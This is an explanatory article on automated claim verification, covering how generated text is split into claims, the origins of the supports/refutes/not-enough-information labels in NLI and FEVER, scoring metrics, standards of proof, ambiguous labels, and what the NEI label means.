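# Verifying generated claims against retrieved evidence with three labels: supports, refutes, not enough information

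## The task: a claim, some evidence and a label

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a set of passages supports a statement, refutes it or does neither. It is the last stage of automated fact-checking, after a person or program has chosen a statement to check and searched for relevant text. The field first focused on statements by politicians and the press. Much of the newer work concerns text that language models write, since they produce fluent sentences that may have no source behind them, and one answer can contain a dozen statements that a reader would otherwise have to look up one at a time. The model or procedure that makes the decision is called the verifier. Its answer, called the label or verdict, is "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information" (NEI).

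Checking a generated answer starts with splitting it into claims, which are statements that a reader can check separately. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Condensed to a sentence, one model's answer was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee and that the number to dial is 119. That sentence contains two claims, and they need separate labels because the number is right and the fee is wrong.

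A language model then turned the claim about the fee into keywords for a web search, which returned the top 30 results. A filter kept only pages from a list of 1,397 domains run by accountable institutions, such as ministries, universities and newspapers. Three annotators received at most ten of these pages. The recorded evidence is a passage stating that ambulance users in Japan "currently bear no charge", and the label is refuted as of 15 February 2026. The label includes a date because Japan could start charging later. A label assigned by human annotators in this way is called a reference label, and researchers score automatic verifiers against it.

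In an automatic pipeline, a model takes the annotators' place. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) examines the stages of a current one. Retrieval returns up to 40 candidate passages, matched by shared words, similar meaning or both, and selection cuts these to a packet of at most eight. A language model, the judge, reads the claim and the packet and returns a label with a written justification. A few fixed rules then check whether a passage backs the label. The paper's working example is an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", which takes three passages to verify: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the third passage shares with the claim is "France", so a search on the claim's words may well miss it.

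If the search does miss it, the claim is still true in the example, but the right label is NEI, because the evidence in the packet doesn't link Mira and Alder to France. A label describes how the evidence bears on the claim, not whether the claim is true. A false claim can therefore be correctly labelled supports. If the ambulance search had returned only a blog post complaining about ambulance bills, supports would have been the right label for that claim, even though the claim is false. Because the choice of sources strongly affects the labels, Niwa and colleagues fixed their list of domains before they searched.

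### Splitting a text into claims

The ambulance sentence is easy to split, but other sentences are harder, and a bad split can make the label wrong before verification begins. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each sentence, a model first decides whether any of it can be checked. It then rewrites the checkable part to stand alone, using the original question and the neighbouring sentences to resolve pronouns and vague references, and cuts the result into minimal factual units.

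Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, require that the source text entail every extracted claim, so that the claims are true if the text is, and that the claims together cover everything checkable in the text. They also require each claim to keep the context it needs, which is harder to judge. In one of their examples, a podcast host with free-market views clashes with John Smith, who supports government regulations, in an episode on electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the electric-vehicle context. A search may find Smith opposing regulation in health care, and the verifier would then label the claim "refutes", although the evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. To test for missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with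 as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately, and check whether the verdicts differ.

It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" holds two claims, but as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) illustrate the problem in *TriQua* with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." If the sentence stays whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim count as unsupported, including the population figure. If a program splits it into bare triples of subject, relation and object, one triple says that France has a population of 64.5 million. That triple omits the year and the exclusion, so it may fail against a source that counts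 the overseas departments. Their method keeps the core statement whole and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers, so that a verifier can mark just one of them as wrong.

Some text yields no claims. Claimify, the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, drops any sentence with an ambiguity that the context cannot settle, such as "They will update the policy next year" where nothing shows who "they" are. Commands, questions and fragments assert nothing, so a verifier has nothing to label. In *VeriFact* (2025), a study of clinical text, 19.8% of the sentences from human-written notes asserted nothing; when a language model extracted the claims instead, the share fell to 0.4%. Text that drops out at this stage never receives a label, so the share of supported claims in an answer does not account for it.

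### Where the three labels come from

The three labels predate today's language models and come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). Systems in early contests only had to decide whether a text entails a hypothesis, yes or no. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, reports on an optional task that split "no" into "contradicts" and "neither". Only about 10% of the cases were contradictions, and the competing systems had trouble detecting them. The US standards institute NIST adopted the three-way decision in its 2008 contest because systems should distinguish a hypothesis that the text leaves unknown from one that it shows to be false, according to its announcement, *TAC 2008 Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) Track*.

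Seven years later, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset that popularised the task for neural networks. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), or that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). The dataset contains 570,152 labelled pairs. Other workers labelled a tenth of them again, and Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Agreement was lowest for neutral,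 at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

In NLI somebody hands the system the premise. FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, took that help away and made the system find its own premise in Wikipedia. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built the dataset, 185,445 claims in all, in two rounds. In the writing round, annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each held a single fact. They then altered each claim in up to six ways. From "Barack Obama toured the UK", for instance, they could produce

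- a rephrasing (he visited some places in the United Kingdom),
- a negation (he has never been to the UK),
- a substitution of something similar (he visited France),
- a substitution of something dissimilar (he attended a dinner at home),
- a more specific claim (he made a state visit to London), or
- a more general one (he visited a country in the EU).

The type of alteration does not determine the label, since a president who toured the UK may also have visited France. Annotators therefore labelled the claims in a separate round, knowing which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They chose between supported, refuted and NEI and, for the first two, marked the sentences that justified their choice. About one claim in six needs more than one sentence as evidence. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, give the example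 "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England", which needs a sentence from her page showing that she is married to Hugh Dancy and one from his showing that he is an English actor. On 7,506 claims labelled by five annotators each, Fleiss kappa was 0.6841. That is close to the overall 0.70 that Bowman and colleagues had reached on a task where annotators did not have to look for evidence. NEI claims have no marked sentences, so anyone who trains a verifier on FEVER has to supply passages for them from elsewhere.

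The first system for the task is now mainly of historical interest, but its results influenced later work. It fetched five Wikipedia pages by weighted word overlap with the claim, picked five sentences from them the same way, and passed these to a neural NLI model. On the test set it chose the right label for 50.91% of claims. When Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for the supported and refuted claims, the figure fell to 31.87%. In a sample of 961 of its failures, the search had found no correct evidence in 58% of cases. The labels carried over from NLI to verification much more easily than the models did. Even with the annotators' own evidence sentences, the same kind of NLI model got only 38.54% right on the development set when trained on the photo captions, where guessing would give 33%, compared with between 81% and 88% when trained on FEVER.

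Thorne and colleagues avoided the words true and false because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting, and because Wikipedia sometimes contradicts itself. In their error analysis, they found one page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world by size and another that ranked it 42nd, so a claim about its rank can be supported or refuted depending on which page the search returns. An NEI label can also change when someone finds new evidence. After the first public contest on the dataset, volunteers and organisers reviewed the evidence that the competing systems had found for 618 claims, most of them hard ones. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, report that 87 claims labelled NEI should now count as supported (44) or refuted (43).

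A long-standing criticism of FEVER is that people invented its claims, often altering a true sentence to make a refuted one. In response, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) introduced a dataset of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Its evidence consists of questions with answers from the web, between two and three per claim, and annotators could use only pages that had appeared before the claim, as far as the search engine's dates allowed. It also adds a fourth label, for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but leave out something important. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this label with a claim that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the answers, emissions fell from 7,371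 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Before a claim entered the dataset, a second annotator had to reach the same verdict from the questions and answers alone. When 100 claims were later re-annotated, agreement was 0.619 on a variant of kappa suited to uneven labels. Of the training claims, 57% are refuted and only 9% are NEI, because journalists tend to pick claims that look false. The 2024 shared task added 1,215 newer claims with a similar imbalance.

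Claims from language models differ from those in both collections. Of the 1,913 that Niwa and colleagues extracted from 170 answers, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% were refuted and 29.2% were NEI; the rest were opinions and other statements that nobody could evaluate. The models made the errors unprompted, and the errors are mixed in with many correct and often incidental claims, since only a quarter of all the claims answer the question directly. No journalist had already investigated such claims, so the annotators had to research each one from scratch, which cost about $7.50 per claim.

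### How researchers score a verifier

When labels are as uneven as these, a verifier can score well by guessing. Suppose the reference labels for ten claims are six "supports", two "refutes" and two "not enough information" (NEI). A verifier that always answers "supports" without reading anything has 60% accuracy, which is the share of all claims it labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each reference label. Here those are 100% for "supports" and 0% for both "refutes" and NEI, so the balanced accuracy is 33%.

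Macro-F1 also penalises a verifier for using a label where it does not belong. For each label, precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of claims with that reference label that the verifier labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a verifier labels every claim "supports" and is right 60% of the time, its precision for that label is 0.6 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.75. F1 is 0 for the two labels it never uses, so its macro-F1, the average of the three scores, is 0.25.

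Another verifier might also get six of the ten right, but a different six. It correctly labels three of the supported claims, both refuted claims and one of the NEI claims. It labels the other supported claims NEI and the other NEI claim supported.

| | Always "supports" | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33% | 67% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The same thing happens on real data. Pavlíček and colleagues tested their pipeline on 100 AVeriTeC claims, 66 of them refuted. Its accuracy with a single search was 65.0%, one point less than a program would get by always answering "refuted". Its balanced accuracy was 57.6%, whereas always answering "refuted" would get 25% because there are four labels.

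All three scores ignore the evidence, so a verifier can find the wrong passage, or none, and still get full credit for guessing the label. The FEVER score counts a supported or refuted claim as correct only if the label is right and the system also returns at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked. If a system labels the Claire Danes claim as supported but returns only the sentence about her marriage, the claim counts toward its accuracy but not its FEVER score. A correct NEI label needs no evidence, so a program that always answers NEI scores 33.33% on FEVER's test set, where the labels occur equally often. That is higher than the 31.87% of the first real system. The winner of the 2018 contest had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%.

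The FEVER score tends to underrate systems because the annotators missed some of the evidence. Thorne and colleagues had a few expert annotators search Wikipedia without a time limit, and the ordinary annotators had marked 72% of the evidence that the experts found. In about a fifth of the first system's sampled failures, the system had found evidence that no annotator had recorded.

The problem is worse on the open web, where the same fact appears in many different wordings and requiring an exact match would reject nearly all of them. The AVeriTeC score therefore uses a measure of text similarity to compare a system's questions and answers with the annotators'. In 2024, a claim whose evidence scored below 0.25 received no credit, even if its label was correct. For the 2025 contest, the organisers replaced that measure with Ev2R, in which a language model makes the comparison, as *Team HUMANE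 at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes. The threshold also applies to NEI claims, so a system needs evidence to get credit for them, which FEVER does not require.

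## What counts as supporting or refuting a claim

Accuracy, macro-F1 and the other scores are calculated on the assumption that the reference labels are correct. But annotators assign those labels according to a standard of proof, a rule about how much the evidence has to show, and this standard differs between datasets. In general terms, evidence supports a claim if someone who accepts the evidence has enough reason to accept the claim, and refutes it if that person has enough reason to reject it. The standard determines how much reason is enough. For many claims, the choice of standard doesn't change the label. Under any standard, for example, a passage stating that ambulance users in Japan bear no charge refutes the claim that they normally pay a fee. The choice matters when the evidence suggests that a claim is true or false without quite stating it.

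### Three standards of proof

The strictest standard requires an explicit statement in the evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedic text generated by a language model, gives its verifier a rule of this type. Evidence supports a claim only if it states the claim or directly implies it, and refutes a claim only if it contains a statement logically incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850.

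A passage can contain a claim word for word without asserting it. A newspaper that reports a rumour about the mayor's resignation is not asserting that the mayor has resigned. After the verifier in *CoVer* (2026) labels a claim "supported", a model rechecks the supporting passages and rejects them if they merely quote a claim, rumour or headline, or if they concern a different entity, time or scope. The verifier has only two labels, so a claim that fails this check becomes "refuted", even if nothing in the evidence contradicts it.

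A looser standard counts a claim as supported if a typical reader would infer it from the evidence. *VetScore* (2026), which tests answers to veterinary questions, tells annotators to accept a claim that "can be reasonably inferred" from the cited excerpts, whether or not they trust the source. Suppose a claim says that a chief executive lost her job over a scandal, and the evidence says that the board announced her immediate departure two days after the scandal broke. The evidence doesn't say why she left, so a verifier that requires an explicit statement should answer "not enough information". Under the looser standard, the label is "supports", because most readers would infer that she left because of the scandal.

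The loosest standard lets a reader accept the most plausible explanation of the evidence, even if the passage never raises it and other explanations remain possible. No sharp line separates this from ordinary reading, but a typical reader mostly stops at what the writer of the passage meant to convey.

### Deduction and abduction

Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, sorted 1,500 pairs of claims and evidence by the type of reasoning that leads from the evidence to the label. In deduction, the reader draws the conclusion directly from the evidence, and the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In abduction, the reader has only partial evidence and picks the most plausible of several hypotheses, which may be false. In their textbook example, all the beans in a bag are white, and somebody who finds some white beans concludes by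 abduction that they came from that bag, although they could have come from another.

One of their examples of deduction is a message of mourning for the "148 passengers and crew" of an Airbus that crashed in the French Alps. According to the evidence, the plane carried 144 passengers and six crew and all 150 people died, so the claim is refuted. Their example of deductive support is looser. The claim is that schools in the French town of Dammartin-en-Goële have closed, residents have to stay indoors and the town is "like warzone". According to the evidence, the schools went into lockdown and the town appealed to residents to stay inside. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues deduce the whole claim from this, but a town can do both without resembling a war zone, so by their own definition the last part doesn't follow. A typical reader might still accept it as a colourful description.

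Their main example of abduction is the claim "Pluto's climate change over the last 14 years is likely a seasonal event." The evidence is that each planet has seasons, that Neptune's seasons last forty years because it takes so long to orbit the sun, and that Neptune's atmospheric temperatures show strong seasonal disturbances. The label is "supports", on the grounds that Pluto is near Neptune and so probably has similar seasons and climate.

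A strict reader would answer NEI because the evidence never mentions Pluto, and a typical reader probably would too. Even under the loosest standard, the support is weak. To find the most plausible explanation for the change on Pluto, a reader would have to compare the seasons with other possible causes, and the evidence describes neither the change nor any other cause. The annotation guidelines contain a different argument for the "supports" label, which is that Pluto used to count as a planet, so it probably has seasons as Neptune does, and since its orbit takes the longest, they probably last more than ten years. Both arguments need facts about Pluto that are not in the evidence.

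The reasoning may look as if it came after the label because of how Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues built the dataset. They took the labels from three existing datasets, and annotators saw each label before naming the type of reasoning that would lead to it. The exercise therefore didn't test whether a reader who had not seen the label would choose it. Language models made more errors on the abductive pairs, but they could answer only "supports" or "refutes", so they couldn't answer "not enough information", as the strict reader would about Pluto.

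In this collection, the label depends on abduction for only 167 of the 1,500 pairs (11%), even though the researchers selected pairs in a way meant to find more of it. Of the 167, 102 concern climate claims like the one about Pluto. The annotators also agreed least about which type of reasoning a pair required in the climate part of the dataset.

### Four disputed inferences

A verifier that applies a stricter standard than the annotators will seem to make mistakes. Pavlíček and colleagues examined fifteen claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted but a model had labelled NEI, even though it had all the evidence the annotators had marked. They describe four kinds of inference that the annotators accepted and the model did not. They call these categories exploratory because Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed them from the first model's written justifications, and nobody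 has validated them independently. The individual cases are still useful for comparing the three standards.

| Claim and evidence | Explicit statement | Typical reader | Most plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim says a film is horror; the passage describes it as science fiction | NEI | Refutes | Refutes |
| The claim says when somebody "started living"; the passage gives a date of birth | Supports or refutes, depending on the date | Same | Same |
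| The claim reports an event; the passages trace the story to a satirical site | NEI | Refutes | Refutes |
| The claim gives a percentage; the passage gives the two counts behind it | Supports or refutes if simple calculation is allowed, otherwise NEI | Supports or refutes | Supports or refutes |

If a passage calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction, a strict reader cannot rule out that it is also horror, since *Alien* is both. A typical reader expects an encyclopedia to mention horror if the film belongs to that genre, and therefore treats the omission as evidence that it does not. This inference works only where the source would have mentioned the fact. The same category includes a passage defining benzodiazepines as a class of drugs, paired with a claim about a music genre of that name. An article about the drugs has little reason to mention the music, so the omission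 is much weaker evidence about whether the genre exists.

The paraphrase is different because it requires no inference beyond understanding the words. The claims come from a second version of FEVER, for which people wrote claims to make verifiers fail. "Started living" is an odd way to say "was born", but without a place or another person in the sentence it can hardly mean anything else. With that reading, even the strictest standard gives a label of supports or refutes. The model seems to have misread the claim, so a stricter standard isn't needed to explain its answer.

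In the satire cases, the model answered that the passages contained no information about the event itself. That is literally correct, but a story that began on a satirical site is far more likely to be made up than to be a real event that the site happened to report first. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that a human fact-checker would be less cautious than the model. Inferring that a claim is false because it came from satire has limits, since satire also mentions real things. If a made-up story about a minister is set during a visit to Paris, its origin is a good reason to reject the story, but it is little evidence of whether the visit took place.

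Arithmetic, by contrast, is deduction. If a passage says that 30 of 120 schools closed, it follows that 25% of them closed, so the rule in *LLMpedia* should allow the inference. A verifier that searches for the percentage itself will still return NEI. The same category also contains judgements that no calculation can settle, such as whether the rules described in a passage are "very strict". These might belong in a separate category, since two typical readers can disagree about them.

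*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that the boundary between "refutes" and "not enough information" is blurred in all the datasets it examines, because annotators differ on how much contradiction is enough to refute a claim. In a sample of errors on climate claims, about 30% were confusions between these two labels. Pavlíček and colleagues argue that whether the model's standard is wrong depends on the label policy, and they suggest that a prompt could state which inferences a verifier may make.

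### Claims with several parts

Evidence can settle one part of a claim and leave another open. Under the logical rule for parts joined by "and", the evidence refutes the claim if it refutes any part, and supports the claim only if it supports every part. Otherwise the label is NEI. The claim about the Airbus contains a true part, that the plane crashed in the French Alps, and a false one, that it carried 148 people. The whole claim is therefore labelled "refutes", which could mislead somebody who sees only the label into thinking there was no crash. Niwa and colleagues had their annotators mark the wrong words in each refuted claim to record which part was false.

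Written policies differ on partial support. *LLMpedia* counts a claim that the evidence only partly addresses as "insufficient". *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods for making language models more accurate, likewise has annotators answer "Cannot tell from evidence" if the evidence covers only part of a claim. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) instead offers a fourth verdict, much like AVeriTeC's fourth label. This verdict also covers claims that the evidence supports only in part and claims that present a correct number misleadingly. Suppose a claim lists four things that a policy supports, and the evidence confirms two and contradicts the other two. A verifier that follows the logical rule should answer "refutes", while one that follows this prompt should choose the fourth verdict. Their accuracy scores would not be comparable, even if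 both understood the evidence perfectly.

### Knowledge from outside the passage

A verifier also needs a rule about how much outside knowledge a reader may use. *AfrIFact* (2026), a dataset for fact-checking in African languages, tells annotators to label a claim NEI if somebody who had only the selected evidence could not verify it. This test doesn't specify how much that person already knows. In the example about the founder of Acme, a passage had to establish that Alder is in France. If she had been born in Paris, few annotators would ask for a passage showing that Paris is in France. Annotators can't literally follow a rule against all outside knowledge, because reading takes some knowledge of the world.

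Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues discuss a claim that Peking University "is in a unitary sovereign state that's located in East Asia". The evidence describes the university as a major Chinese research university in Beijing. The answer should be "supports" if readers may use their general knowledge that China is such a state, and "not enough information" if they may not. The reference label is "refutes", which fits neither rule because nothing in the passage conflicts with the claim. All the models answered "supports". Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues treat this as a failure to pay attention to the claim, but the error seems much more likely to be in the label.

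### Whether every claim has one correct label

If the label depends on the standard, and different standards suit different purposes, then some claims may have no single correct label. Two people can agree on what a passage says and still choose different labels because one is stricter. Scoring a verifier against either person's label then partly measures whether it shares that person's standard. A stronger argument is that some claims would have no single correct label even under a shared standard, because the claim or the passage is too vague.

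There is some evidence for the stronger version. In *FECT* (2025), people checked claims that AI systems had made about contact-centre conversations, then discussed their labels over several sessions. They could agree that a customer was satisfied when messages implied it, but not on claims about sentiment, or about how two things in the conversation were related, when no particular message settled the matter. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators could also report that they were unsure. On claims where at least one did so, agreement fell to 0.38 on alpha, which is interpreted like kappa.

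In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such cases are, using 1,749 statements and their documents from 14 benchmarks. They used two labels, "attributable" and "not attributable". The second combines "refutes" with "not enough information", so their results only show whether a statement is supported or not.

The researchers had four language models label every statement. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on 40% of the statements. Another language model then checked whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound, which left 344 statements for people to examine. Two of the researchers read each one and decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. They concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong for 117 statements, or 6.7% of the collection, and that the model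 was wrong for 68. They classified the other 159, or 9.1%, as ambiguous and put them in a dataset called GrayFacts. They corrected the wrong labels and put the remaining statements in a second dataset, ClearFacts.

Seo and colleagues found four main types of ambiguity:

| Type | Share of GrayFacts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document refers to a photographer as "Richardson"; the statement is about Terry Richardson |
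| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says a tweet "was a joke, and no offense was meant"; the statement says it apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A reader has to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds; the statement says "around 198" |

These examples differ in how ambiguous they are. "Around" allows for rounding, so 197.9 pounds supports "around 198" under any reasonable standard. A rule about outside knowledge would settle the football example. The apology is harder because typical readers could disagree about whether "no offense was meant" is an apology. Only cases like this lack a single correct label in the stronger sense, and the 9.1% figure doesn't show how many there are.

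The count also depends on how Seo and colleagues found the cases. They didn't examine statements on which all four models agreed with the benchmark, so they may have missed some ambiguous ones. But they read a model's argument against the label before deciding, which may have made some labels look more doubtful. In the first round, the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the statements. An earlier filter had removed about 42% of the candidate statements as too vague to verify or as opinion. Partly for this reason, the researchers warn against assuming that 16% of the labels in the original benchmarks are wrong or ambiguous.

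Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for verification, fell from second place to fifth, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. Larger models gained more. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 and moved from third place to second. First place and the last four places stayed the same. Some of the change comes from the method, because the researchers reviewed only labels that conflicted with the verdicts of strong language models, and correcting or removing those labels favours models that give similar verdicts. They left the four models used to select the labels out of the ranking, but o1's verdicts may well have conflicted with many of the same labels.

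The same selection helps explain the strange scores on GrayFacts, where o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5. Random guessing between two labels would give roughly 50. GrayFacts consists of statements on which at least one strong model contradicted the benchmark, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suspect that the scores are low because the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. Agreement between models is more informative because it doesn't involve the benchmark labels. Two of the best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

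People can agree much more often than these figures suggest. When Niwa and colleagues gave two more annotators 50 claims with the passages used for the original judgements, all three sets of labels matched for 94% of the claims. The sample is small, and the first annotators had already found the relevant passages, but the result suggests that much disagreement over labels comes from people looking at different evidence.

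### What clearer instructions can settle

When annotators disagree about the same passage, unclear instructions may be the cause. Annotators don't have to invent their own standard if they know whether to consider arithmetic, general knowledge or a passage's satirical origin. Worked examples can help with cases that a general rule doesn't cover, and they are easy to add to a language model's prompt.

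Seo and colleagues used ClearFacts to compare a prompt containing only instructions with one that also contained nine worked examples, three for each of "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Adding the examples improved results for all but one of the language models. Macro-F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1, from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o and from 67.2 to 73.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The exact choice of examples mattered little for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets made in the same way.

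However, the two prompts also differ in their instructions. Under the first, a document can support a statement by strongly implying it. The second requires the model to use only information in the document and to answer "not attributable" if any part of the statement is missing. The gain could therefore come from the examples, the stricter standard or both. ClearFacts also leaves out the statements that the researchers found ambiguous, so the higher scores don't show that examples resolve ambiguity.

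The effect of the second prompt is easier to interpret on GrayFacts. With the same documents, changing from the first prompt to the second reduced the share of statements o1 labelled as attributable from 86.7% to 60.0% for contextually ambiguous statements and from 80.9% to 55.3% for linguistically ambiguous ones. Neither set of answers is more accurate, because these statements have no agreed labels. Two reports on the share of supported claims in a text are therefore comparable only if their verifiers used the same standard.

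The contact-centre discussions show that clearer instructions will not remove every disagreement. *VeriTrail* suggests that datasets could record the distribution of annotators' answers alongside the single label. Evaluations could then distinguish a verifier that answers "supports" where the annotators were evenly split from one that contradicts all of them.

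## What "not enough information" means and why it is a separate label

Under any standard of proof, some evidence will neither establish a claim nor contradict it, and a verifier labels such cases "not enough information" (NEI). Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that NEI is a property of a claim and its evidence together, so the same claim can be NEI with one set of passages and refuted with another.

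A stricter standard produces more NEI labels. Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to err on the side of caution. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer suggests that "Shakira is Canadian" is false, but they wanted the claim labeled NEI because a person can hold two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough for "refuted".

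### Five routes to the same label

A system can return NEI for largely unrelated reasons. The table illustrates them with an invented claim, "The school opened in 1920 with 40 pupils".

| Reason for NEI | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is silent | The passages describe the school's location and its art courses | Another source |
| The evidence covers only part of the claim | A passage gives the year but not the number of pupils | A source for the missing part |
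| The search missed a passage | The school's website gives both facts, but the search did not return that page | A better search |
| The model is unsure | A passage mentions "two classes of twenty" in the school's first year, and the model cannot decide whether that settles the number | A stronger model or a human reader |
| The software falls back to NEI | The model answers "supports" but cites no passage, so a rule changes the label | Checking the model's original answer |

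Only the first two reasons describe the evidence that the verifier read, and even these are hard to separate. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators examine evidence related to a claim that might not settle it. The annotators agreed in 94.8% of cases on whether the evidence was insufficient. When they also had to name the kind of insufficiency, such as partial evidence or a near miss, they agreed in only 54.9%.

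Prompts differ in how finely they divide cases of partial evidence. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims by asking questions about them, a claim is labeled NEI if some part of it has no answer or if the answers are ambiguous. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks clinical answers against quotations from medical guidelines and has the judge decide whether a claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds a new one. For example, if a guideline states that a drug helps some patients with asthma, the claim that it helps all of them overstates the guideline and could be fixed with weaker wording. The claim that the drug is safe during pregnancy adds a new point, which needs its own source.

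NEI is the right label when the search misses a passage, as in the example about the founder of Acme, but it does not mean that no evidence exists. FEVER's annotators were supposed to use NEI only if nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, whereas a verifier receives only the few sentences that its search returned. If the decisive sentence is not among them, the verifier's correct answer of NEI will not match the reference label and may lose points.

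An unsure model or a software rule can produce NEI even when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues detect these cases by checking whether the packet of passages contains a complete set of the evidence that annotators marked. If it does and the system still returns NEI, they can look up whether the model chose that label or a rule overrode the model.

### False, uncheckable and disputed claims

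A claim labelled NEI may be true or false, and the label isn't evidence for either. It also doesn't show whether anyone could ever check the claim. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers, let annotators submit an empty list of evidence for claims on which the public web has no information, such as claims about personal experience. No search will settle whether somebody dreamt about a lake last night, but the school's opening year may well be in an archive. A verifier that reads only the passages can't easily distinguish these cases, because the passages lack the needed information in both.

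Vague claims often get the "not enough information" (NEI) label too. *Peerify* (2026) checks statements in peer reviews against the manuscripts under review. Its version of NEI, "Not Determined", covers statements that are too vague to verify, that concern outside work the manuscript doesn't discuss, or on which the manuscript has no relevant evidence. Another source might settle a statement about outside work, but a vague statement needs rewriting before anyone can check it.

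Conflicting evidence differs from insufficient evidence because the passages do address the claim. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for such cases, but a system with three labels has to use one of the three. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) describe a system that finds the sentence that most strongly supports a claim and the one that most strongly contradicts it, scores each between 0 and 1, and subtracts the second score from the first. The result is 0 whether both scores are 0.05 or both are 0.95. They acknowledge that the first case is ignorance and the second disagreement, and leave separating them in the confidence score to future work. The two cases do get different labels, but the difference is unhelpful because the system gives contradiction priority and would label the disputed claim "refutes" however strong the support for it.

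One can also argue that a lack of evidence should count against a claim. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim, so a reader should not accept it until evidence establishes it. Its "refute" label therefore covers both contradiction and "substantive absence", and a separate label, "uncertain", covers evidence that addresses the claim without resolving it. This is a reasonable policy for deciding what to accept. But as the paper explains, "refute" then means only that acceptance is unwarranted. A claim that nobody has studied gets the same label as one that experiments have disproved, and most people who see only the label will think the claim is false.

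The absence of a fact is evidence against a claim when the verifier has everything in which the fact would appear. *Peerify* uses "Not Supported" both when a manuscript contradicts a statement and when the content is "demonstrably absent" from it. If a reviewer writes that the manuscript reports a test on a certain dataset, and the complete manuscript contains no such test, the reviewer is wrong. This inference works because the statement is about the manuscript and the verifier has all of it. A few passages from a web search almost never include everything in which a fact would appear.

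### The case for a separate label

The argument for NEI starts from logic: evidence that doesn't mention a fact doesn't contradict it. The verification prompt in *LLMpedia* turns this into a rule for the language model that acts as judge. If the evidence does not mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient" and never "refuted". Two of the prompt's worked examples have the verdict "insufficient":

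- The claim is that a school was founded in 1920, and the evidence states only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes.
- The claim is that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum, and the evidence contains no mention of the Bauhaus or of any influence.

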